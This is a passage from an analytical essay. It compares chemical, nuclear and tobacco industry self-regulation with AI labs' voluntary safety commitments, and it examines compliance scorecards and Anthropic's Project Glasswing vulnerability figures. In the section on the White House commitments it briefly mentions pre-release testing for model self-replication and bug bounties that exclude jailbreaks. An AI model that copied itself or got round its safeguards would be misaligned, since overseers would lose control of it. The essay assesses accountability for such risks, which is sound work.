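That figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. The earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and used a different measure (air pollution per employee), found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The method also assumes that learning to clean up one plant does not make it much cheaper for a firm to clean up its others. Statistical checks found no evidence against this assumption, but they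 cannot prove it. Like King and Lenox, both versions found no average benefit. In the working paper, the programme significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

### What happened to accidents

The same two economists found the opposite in a separate study of accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. For accidents that involved a process safety failure or a breach of rules related to the codes, the estimated reduction was 86 per cent.

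This is the best evidence that Responsible Care did any good, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, covers 304 accidents serious enough to kill someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only when the members' rate is compared with a model's estimate of what it would have been without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members did run larger and more hazardous plants, but that is a large difference to rest on a model's estimate. The main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so if the programme had done nothing, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one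 time in ten. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with similar non-member plants, gives a smaller benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the observed rate of 1.59, that would be a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. Even on this estimate, the programme would have saved about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because the two goals carry different costs and rewards for firms. An explosion exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers have strong reasons to help prevent one. Prevention depends in large part on management attention, which is comparatively cheap. Responsible Care increased that attention by making chief executives sign the annual reports and face their counterparts at regional meetings.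 Cutting pollution usually takes capital to redesign a process or treat the waste, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in question, so a firm that cut them might gain nothing. On this account, self-regulation helps firms do what is already in their financial interest but does little to make them accept a loss.

The benefit may also have faded. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. Either most of the programme's benefit came early or non-members caught up. If they caught up by learning from members, that would be a kind of success, but these data cannot show whether that happened.

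After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, according to the slides, a US national commission recommended that offshore drillers adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether that programme prevented accidents.

### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be unbiased and well placed to see what each firm was doing. The association took a step towards this in 2002, when it decided to make independent certification compulsory. From 2005, accredited auditors inspected members' headquarters and plants. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

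Two overlapping groups of economists tested for an effect by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. This difference-in-differences design cancels out trends that affect the whole industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and reports no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

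Part of the explanation is that the programme asked the auditors to certify members' management systems. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an early draft under the same title that a performance standard sets an acceptable level of pollution, whereas a management standard requires only that a firm have a process for setting environmental goals, pursuing them and checking progress. A company with modest goals and tidy records can pass. The auditors were outsiders and may have been well informed, but the members still chose their own targets.

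Government rules also came to cover most of the activities that Responsible Care required. They covered 13 per cent in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Certifying that members did what the law already required of every firm would probably not set them apart. Li and colleagues suggest that certification added no pressure to prevent accidents because every firm already had an interest in preventing them.

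Neither finding shows that certification is useless in general. The chemical industry modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut their pollution more than others did. The accident data may also be too sparse to show an effect. The larger sample in Li and colleagues' draft contains 23 accidents at members' facilities from 2005 to 2010. If certification had prevented one accident in four, there would have been about eight fewer accidents across more than 400 facilities over those six years, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

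The same draft also contains a small piece of evidence about openness. The researchers needed the association's membership lists for 2002 to 2004 to know which plants to count as members. They telephoned and emailed repeatedly, but the association refused, so they had to guess. The programme was meant to win public trust and was bringing in independent auditors during those years.

### The nuclear operators' institute

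The standard example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees, its main chronicler, took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from a remark by the institute's first chairman. In a passage that Barnett and King quote, the chairman recalled that the accident had made operators see that an event at any plant in the country would affect every other plant: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

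The chemical companies had felt much the same after Bhopal, but the nuclear operators created a stronger system. Their institute sends teams to inspect plants, including experienced staff from other operators who can recognize a badly run control room. It grades what the teams find and shares the results with the chief executives of the other companies. An executive whose plant does badly has to face these peers, whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident at that plant.

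The institute could also turn to a regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The institute therefore had access to a penalty that no trade association could lawfully have imposed, and it rarely had to use it.

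Rees concluded that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but his evidence is a detailed account of how the institute changed what operators did, which is a different kind of evidence from that on chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to adopt a programme at the same time. This happened in nuclear power, so there is no group of non-members to compare with, and nobody can measure the size of the institute's effect that way. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement is due to the regulator.

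King and Lenox mention two other conditions that helped. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited economic competition between them. An operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not have to worry much about losing customers to a rival.

### The tobacco industry's research bodies

In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the leading American cigarette manufacturers placed a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said they put their responsibility for customers' health above every other consideration, and they promised to pay for research into smoking. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a board of scientific advisers and funded scientists at respected universities for several decades. Much of the work was sound, but a good deal of it dealt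 with the basic biology of disease and did not test whether cigarettes caused it.

Lawsuits, mainly in the 1990s, forced the companies to release internal papers that revealed the purpose of the research. In a 1972 memorandum, an official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, described a strategy that the industry had followed for nearly twenty years. It included creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, and calling for objective research as the only way to resolve the question. The companies dissolved the council under their 1998 settlement with the American states, and in 2006 a US federal court found that they had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

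Responsible Care's records suggest that the association wanted better performance, but not enough to enforce it. The tobacco bodies were worse, because their research programme served to delay a conclusion that would have hurt sales. Counting grants or publications would not have exposed this, since both were real. An observer in the 1960s could have looked at which questions the industry avoided funding. Another warning sign was that the industry kept calling the matter open after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

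Historians know the purpose of these bodies because courts made their files public. Few other industries have had their private discussions of a safety programme exposed so thoroughly, so the known cases of outright bad faith are probably an undercount, though nobody knows by how much.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The table lists each scheme's design alongside its results. Responsible Care appears as two schemes, before and after certification became compulsory, because the checks were so different.

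| Scheme | What members had to do | Who checked | What a poor performer faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989 to 2001 | Adopt management practices and choose their own targets | The firm itself, with optional verification of its systems from 1994 | Pressure from other executives, but no known expulsion | King and Lenox found no faster fall in pollution; Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents, with some uncertainty |
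| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Run a certified management system | Accredited outside auditors | Failure to gain the certificate that membership required | Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible change in emissions, and Li and colleagues none in accidents |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Run plants to a standard that other operators would accept | Visiting teams that included other operators' staff | Embarrassment before other chief executives, and referral to a regulator that could close the plant | Rees judged it highly successful, without a comparison group |
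| Tobacco research bodies | Pay for research | Nobody with access to the companies' plans, until the lawsuits | Nothing | Decades of delay in accepting the evidence on smoking |

The table has only four rows, and several features change at once from one row to the next, so it cannot show which feature mattered most. It does count against the popular idea that bringing in outside auditors is enough, because the chemical industry did so and its measured results did not change. The nuclear institute relied largely on insiders, who inspected actual operations and had a regulator's backing.

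On paper, Responsible Care is the closest match to the AI initiatives. A lab's safety framework is largely a set of procedures, and the lab chooses its own thresholds, much as chemical firms chose their own targets. Antitrust law would limit how far labs could punish one another, as it limited the chemical association. But the AI initiatives have two advantages. The largest labs are so prominent that each has a big stake in the whole industry's reputation, and a handful of firms can watch one another more easily than 160 can. King and Lenox found that large, well-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they also had a big stake in their industry's reputation. However, getting firms to join was never the difficulty, and having prominent members did not make the programme work.

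The split between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI labs better than any single number from other industries. Sharing warnings about attacks resembles preventing accidents, and holding back a profitable model resembles cutting unregulated pollution. Project Glasswing is partly like accident prevention, because many of its participants are repairing software they sell or depend on.

The nuclear case applies only partly to AI. Both industries have few companies and a shared fear of one disaster, but a lab that pauses may lose its lead within months, whereas American utilities were not racing to build a more powerful reactor. Nuclear inspectors also had decades of experience with a fairly stable technology, and no one has comparable experience of how a frontier lab is run safely. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it provides no counterpart to the nuclear regulator, which could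 close a plant. If a government acquired the power to stop a dangerous release and the staff to judge when to use it, an AI industry body would be much better placed to repeat what the nuclear institute did. Whether outside audits of labs can do part of the same job depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine.

The tobacco industry, the comparison that most tempts critics of AI labs, resembles them in how it funded research but much less in how it discussed harm. Cigarette companies denied or obscured the harm their products caused, whereas leading labs publish policies that name catastrophic risks from theirs. But labs also pay for much of the research on the risks of their own models, and they could fund many respectable papers while avoiding questions whose answers would cost them money. It therefore matters who chooses the questions and whether researchers can publish answers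 the sponsor dislikes.

The rarity of the worst AI harms limits all these comparisons. King and Lenox chose to measure emissions partly because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a firm's performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did study accidents, but even with 23,780 plant-years of records, their result was only marginally significant. Six AI labs over five years would provide 30 lab-years. If, for illustration, each lab independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of no catastrophe in those five years. Even at an intolerable 9.5 per cent a year, the chance of none would still be one in twenty. A few quiet years after a pledge are therefore almost no evidence that it worked, and a study like the ones on chemicals will not be possible for catastrophic risks.

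The starting odds to draw from this evidence are a matter of judgement. A joint scheme built like the early Responsible Care, with self-chosen targets, self-assessment and no real penalty, seems to have perhaps a 20 or 25 per cent chance of measurably reducing a harm that falls mainly on outsiders. Where the members themselves would suffer from the harm and senior people see one another's results, near-even odds are defensible. Inspection of actual operations, backed by a regulator able to stop them, would justify higher odds, though the case for that rests largely on one industry. Economists disagree even about well-studied schemes such as the 33/50 Program, so these figures should be revised quickly when there is good evidence about the initiative itself.

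## Pinning down the promise and checking whether it was kept

Evidence about the initiative itself can still change the starting odds from other industries a lot, and the easiest evidence to get is the wording of the promise. Most AI pledges mix sentences a company could break with ones it could hardly fail to keep. Scoring the pledge as a whole gives companies credit for the easy sentences, so it helps to separate the two kinds first.

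### Turning a pledge into claims that could be false

Checking a promise requires knowing beforehand what would count as breaking it. This means dividing the pledge into single actions and asking who has to do each one, by when, to what standard, and who would know if it had not happened. For AI pledges, it also helps to ask which models the promise covers.

The White House commitments of July 2023 include both very vague and very specific clauses. In the seventh commitment, on risks to society, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. The first commitment, on testing before release, specifically mentions checking whether a model can replicate itself.

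| | Vague clause: protecting children | Precise clause: testing for self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each company | Each company |
| What must it do? | Anything that protects children | Test whether the model can copy itself |
| By when? | No date | Before release |
| To what standard? | None | None for how thorough the test must be |
| Who would know? | Nobody, because nobody can say what counts | The company, and outsiders if it publishes its tests |
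| What would break the promise? | Doing nothing at all for children | Releasing a covered model without the test |

The clause on self-replication was precise enough to check. A year after the companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it did not test for it specifically, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. Readers may disagree about whether that substitute is good enough, but Meta has confirmed that it did not run the specific test. No company would have had to make a similar admission about the clause on children, because almost any company can point to something it does for them.

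The precise clause still has a gap, because the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. A company with a slightly weaker model could argue that the commitment didn't cover it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

A clause can also look precise when it isn't. The companies promised incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through bug bounties (payments for each flaw reported). It is easy to check whether a company has a bounty programme, but the clause didn't specify which flaws the programme had to cover. According to Transformer, OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an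 independent researcher who tracks the labs, thought that even a bounty with such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

The same questions apply to a consortium. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so giving less would not break the promise. It also announced a donation to open-source security groups, which could contradict the claim if it were false.

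Some precautions make the results harder to dispute. The judge should save a dated copy of the pledge, because companies revise and remove pages. A second person should score the same clauses independently. The judge should also use separate verdicts for promises that were broken, promises that nobody has shown to be kept, and clauses too vague to test.

### How 16 companies did on the White House promises

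In a 2025 conference paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues applied a method like this to all eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

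Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 per cent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half of the final answers were yes. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. To score the clause on trust and safety teams, for example, they had to decide that a company must name such a team and show that it has adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

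OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports imply 17.)

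A few of the points are worth little. Four indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies with no models that generate either received all four points without doing anything. Every company also earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

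The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for everyone else. This looks like the opposite of Responsible Care, in which dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join. Membership helped to earn one of the 30 points directly, but that explains very little of the gap. More of it may be explained by how well the commitments suited these companies. Several of the others mostly do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for companies with different roles.

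The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies have disclosed. The companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A zero for guarding weights could therefore mean that a company guards them badly, that it guards them well but doesn't disclose how, or that it has few weights to guard. Companies have good reason to withhold a detailed account of their security measures, since it would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

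Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for testing across all the types of risk named in the commitments. Yet Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and news reports so that each company would control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but a high score then shows that a company has described the right activities, and is much weaker evidence of how well it carried them out.

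Companies' claims of compliance also need checking. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what is public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic set a better example with a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it does not prove compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments require something similar, such as a public report six months after signing.

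### Who met the Seoul deadline

Companies at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in February 2025. That promise is easy to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and several other companies published theirs in the week of the summit.

By early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included 12 frameworks. They came from those three companies and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. xAI's was still a draft, and the company did not publish the final version until August 2025, about six months late. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

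Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, making 20 in all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) reports that eight had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. Whether the number is six or eight depends on whether to count IBM's and Samsung's documents, which do not deal with severe risks from frontier models. The Seoul text requires a focus on severe risks, so eight is the better figure.

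The deadline seems to have had most of its effect by the time it passed. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12 companies. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Z.ai's chief executive has signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, but signing a letter is easier than writing a framework that outsiders can hold the company to.

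Failing to publish is a bad sign, though some cases may have an innocent explanation. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has stopped building such models might think it has nothing to write about. It could still publish a short statement saying that it has stopped.

The Seoul text also requires a company's framework to explain how the company chose its thresholds for intolerable risk, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Compliance with these requirements has been much weaker.

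### What the frameworks commit labs to

The most detailed examination of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scores zero if it does not mention the subject, 50 per cent if it covers it moderately well, and 100 per cent if its coverage is exemplary.

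Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. The researchers chose an aspirational standard and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the same weights. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

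The gap is widest in governance, where combining the companies' best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20 per cent. G42, an Emirati company, commits to annual external audits, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Other industries have long used such practices, so a lab without them has probably chosen not to adopt them. The best practices in risk analysis would together score only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do parts of it well.

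There are two reasons to be cautious about the 54 per cent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are less dangerous can make strict promises without giving up much. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

The most important finding for judging compliance is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A lab that promises only that it may pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it difficult to predict what a company will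 do or to determine whether it has kept its commitments.

Several promises also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. An outsider checking such a promise would need to know what other companies' models can do and how well those companies protect them. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking a promise.

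The study has the opposite weakness to Wang and colleagues' paper. Stelling and colleagues score only the text of the frameworks, so a company that makes a firm promise gets full credit even if it breaks it. xAI ties for the highest score with its promise to publicly disclose its risk assessments, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results.

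### Room to change a young policy

Labs can reasonably defend loose wording. Nobody has managed the risks of such models before, and a rule that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A rigid threshold could force a company to spend effort on a minor risk while a more serious one develops. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototype rules in action.

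The Seoul commitments allow for this by accepting that a company's approach may evolve, provided that the company publicly explains the changes and its reasons. That condition is itself a promise that outsiders can check. A lab can therefore write a precise rule and change it later, as long as it keeps the old version available and says why it made the change. Readers can then disagree with its reasons, which the lab would never have to give if the rule were vague from the start.

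Policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, with five from February 2026 or later. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy for a particular model has to find the version in force when it made the decision about that model.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the frameworks from Google DeepMind and xAI. Google's earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with the example of doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and added a provision that lets it consider how little risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.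 An outsider could have tried to test the old threshold and asked which of the councils had approved a release. The new wording makes both harder, whether or not Google's internal practice changed.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having external experts test its safeguards. The August 2025 version drops that commitment and says that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The August version removed the thresholds, so someone who reads only that version will find no limit that Grok 4 exceeded. In xAI's defence, the February document was openly a draft and so subject to revision, but it was also the only framework xAI had published when the Seoul deadline passed.

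Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of these changes. They note, though, that Anthropic explained at length why version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. That explanation met the Seoul condition, but it doesn't settle whether the change was wise, because a company can openly explain a change that weakens its policy.

How much flexibility is acceptable depends on the framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk and those that let outsiders hold it to account, and find that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn. That may be enough for a lab's own engineers, but not for a legislator considering a framework as a substitute for regulation, or for a court in a jurisdiction that now penalises companies for violating their own frameworks.

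The timing of a promised action can matter as much as the wording of the promise. Companies usually promise to test a model before public release, but their own staff may start using it much earlier. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how its external tests related to internal use. OpenAI said that external testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which would not break a promise to test before public release. The other eight may have done the same or worse, and OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure.

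### What each scorecard measures

Scorecards save a judge a lot of work, but they measure different things. The most comprehensive current one is the *AI Safety Index*, whose Summer 2026 edition came out in July. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

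The Index's breadth makes it useful for comparing companies but hard to use for judging whether one of them kept a promise. Its indicators include governance, privacy, military work, safety research and whistleblower protection. One records whether a company has endorsed the open letter against superintelligence, which reflects its view of a policy proposal and has little to do with whether it keeps its word. Another records whether the company answered the Institute's survey. The experts decide for themselves how to weight the indicators within each area, so readers cannot calculate how much any one indicator contributed to a grade.

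A company's grade could also fall between editions without any change in its behaviour, because the summer edition added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, and one expert was new to the panel. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' individual claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a different kind of scorecard, which appeared in December 2026 and tracks how leading models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. Results differed widely between models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

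| Scorecard | What it scores | Evidence used | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether 16 companies did what they promised the White House | The companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | Work that a company described well and did badly |
| Stelling and colleagues | How complete and firm 12 safety frameworks are | The text of the frameworks | A company that ignores its framework |
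| Future of Life Institute | The general safety conduct of nine companies | Public documents, news, test results and a survey, to June 2026 | A specific broken promise, outweighed by good marks elsewhere |
| The tracker that Whitehead describes | How models behave as agents | The models' behaviour | A company that breaks promises about anything else |

These differences can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. The Index places Google well ahead because it also counts research and other conduct. Neither ranking is wrong, but the first is more useful for judging which company has left itself less room for excuses, and the second for getting a general impression of how the two companies behave.

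The first three scorecards all put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, but this is weaker confirmation than three separate studies would normally provide, because all three rely heavily on what companies choose to publish and both labs publish a lot. The Index also takes its safety framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel did all the grading. The tracker is based on how models behave, not on what companies publish, but good behaviour by a model does not show that its developer kept a promise about security, outside testing or when to stop.

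## Measuring results instead of activity

A lab can keep its promises without making anyone safer. Anthropic would keep its Glasswing pledge by giving away the usage credits it promised, even if nobody fixed the flaws that participants found. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence of whether the risk fell.

An activity metric counts what an initiative did, such as flaws found, tests run or documents published. An outcome metric measures the change in harm or exposure, such as flaws fixed in software people use. Activity figures are available sooner and help show where work is getting stuck, but a lab can usually raise them just by spending more. Anthropic could add thousands of suspected flaws to its total by running its models for another month, but users would be no safer until somebody fixed the software.

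Finding a software flaw reduces risk only once users install a fix (a patch). Before that, someone has to confirm that what a model flagged is not a false alarm, and the software's maintainers have to receive a report, write the patch and release it. Of the figures Anthropic publishes, the number of patches comes closest to measuring an outcome, but Anthropic warns that maintainers may release a patch that few people install.

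### Glasswing's first results

Glasswing's partners search their own products and publish little about what they find. Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Most of the published figures come from this work.

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published results from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

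| Stage | Flaws | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 | The model |
| Candidates rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
| High or critical candidates reviewed | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) | The same reviewers |
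| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Reviewers, maintainers or the model |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers |

Most of the drop from 23,019 to 75 is not due to model errors. The reviewers had not yet looked at 4,450 of the 6,202 serious candidates, and they confirmed nine in ten of those they had. They agreed less often with the model's severity ratings, lowering almost a third of the real flaws to medium or low.

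Anthropic multiplied the 6,202 serious candidates by the 62.4 per cent confirmation rate and concluded that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is reasonable if the reviewed candidates resemble the rest, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

The flaws counted at one stage of the table also didn't always pass through the stage before it. Some maintainers ask for findings immediately, without an outside check, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 flaws this way. It counted these direct reports by the model's own severity ratings, which put 175 of them at high or critical. About a third of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers had therefore not gone through the review described in the rows above.

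### The dispute over the November figures

Anthropic tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard. By 2 November, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models had found 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. On 22 May, the dashboard had listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched (reproduced in Openwall, 2026). Reports therefore roughly tripled in five months, while patches rose more than sixfold.

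A week later VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much bleaker account of the same programme. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Garrity's post ends with an advertisement for the company's products, and thinks this helps to explain the sharp tone without making the numbers wrong. (Cornelißen also has a commercial interest, as the operator of a smaller AI scanner.)

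Garrity took the numbers from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list that sits alongside the dashboard. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the code, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite it. Until the disclosure period ends, the entry does not name the software or the type of flaw. "Made public" therefore overstates how open the 7,349 entries are, since outsiders still can't examine most of them.

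*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, 217 that it had marked as fixed, and 193 that it had yet to report. The other entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 that had been withdrawn.

Garrity seems to misread the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic sits on them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already reported can appear among the withdrawn entries instead, along with retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing. The duplicates still count against Anthropic because they inflated its total of findings. In some cases it had counted the same bug twice as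 a report to maintainers, and it lowered its published totals in November to correct this.

A more serious disagreement concerns the number of fixes. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, as the number of entries marked fixed rose from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed in September that the two counts didn't match and wondered whether anyone had reviewed the ledger properly. Anthropic may mark an entry as fixed only when it reveals the details, which could explain the gap. This is consistent with Garrity being able to tell that the 202 fixes covered 113 projects, since the ledger names a project only after the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's definitions don't settle the question,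 and Poireault got no reply from the company before publishing.

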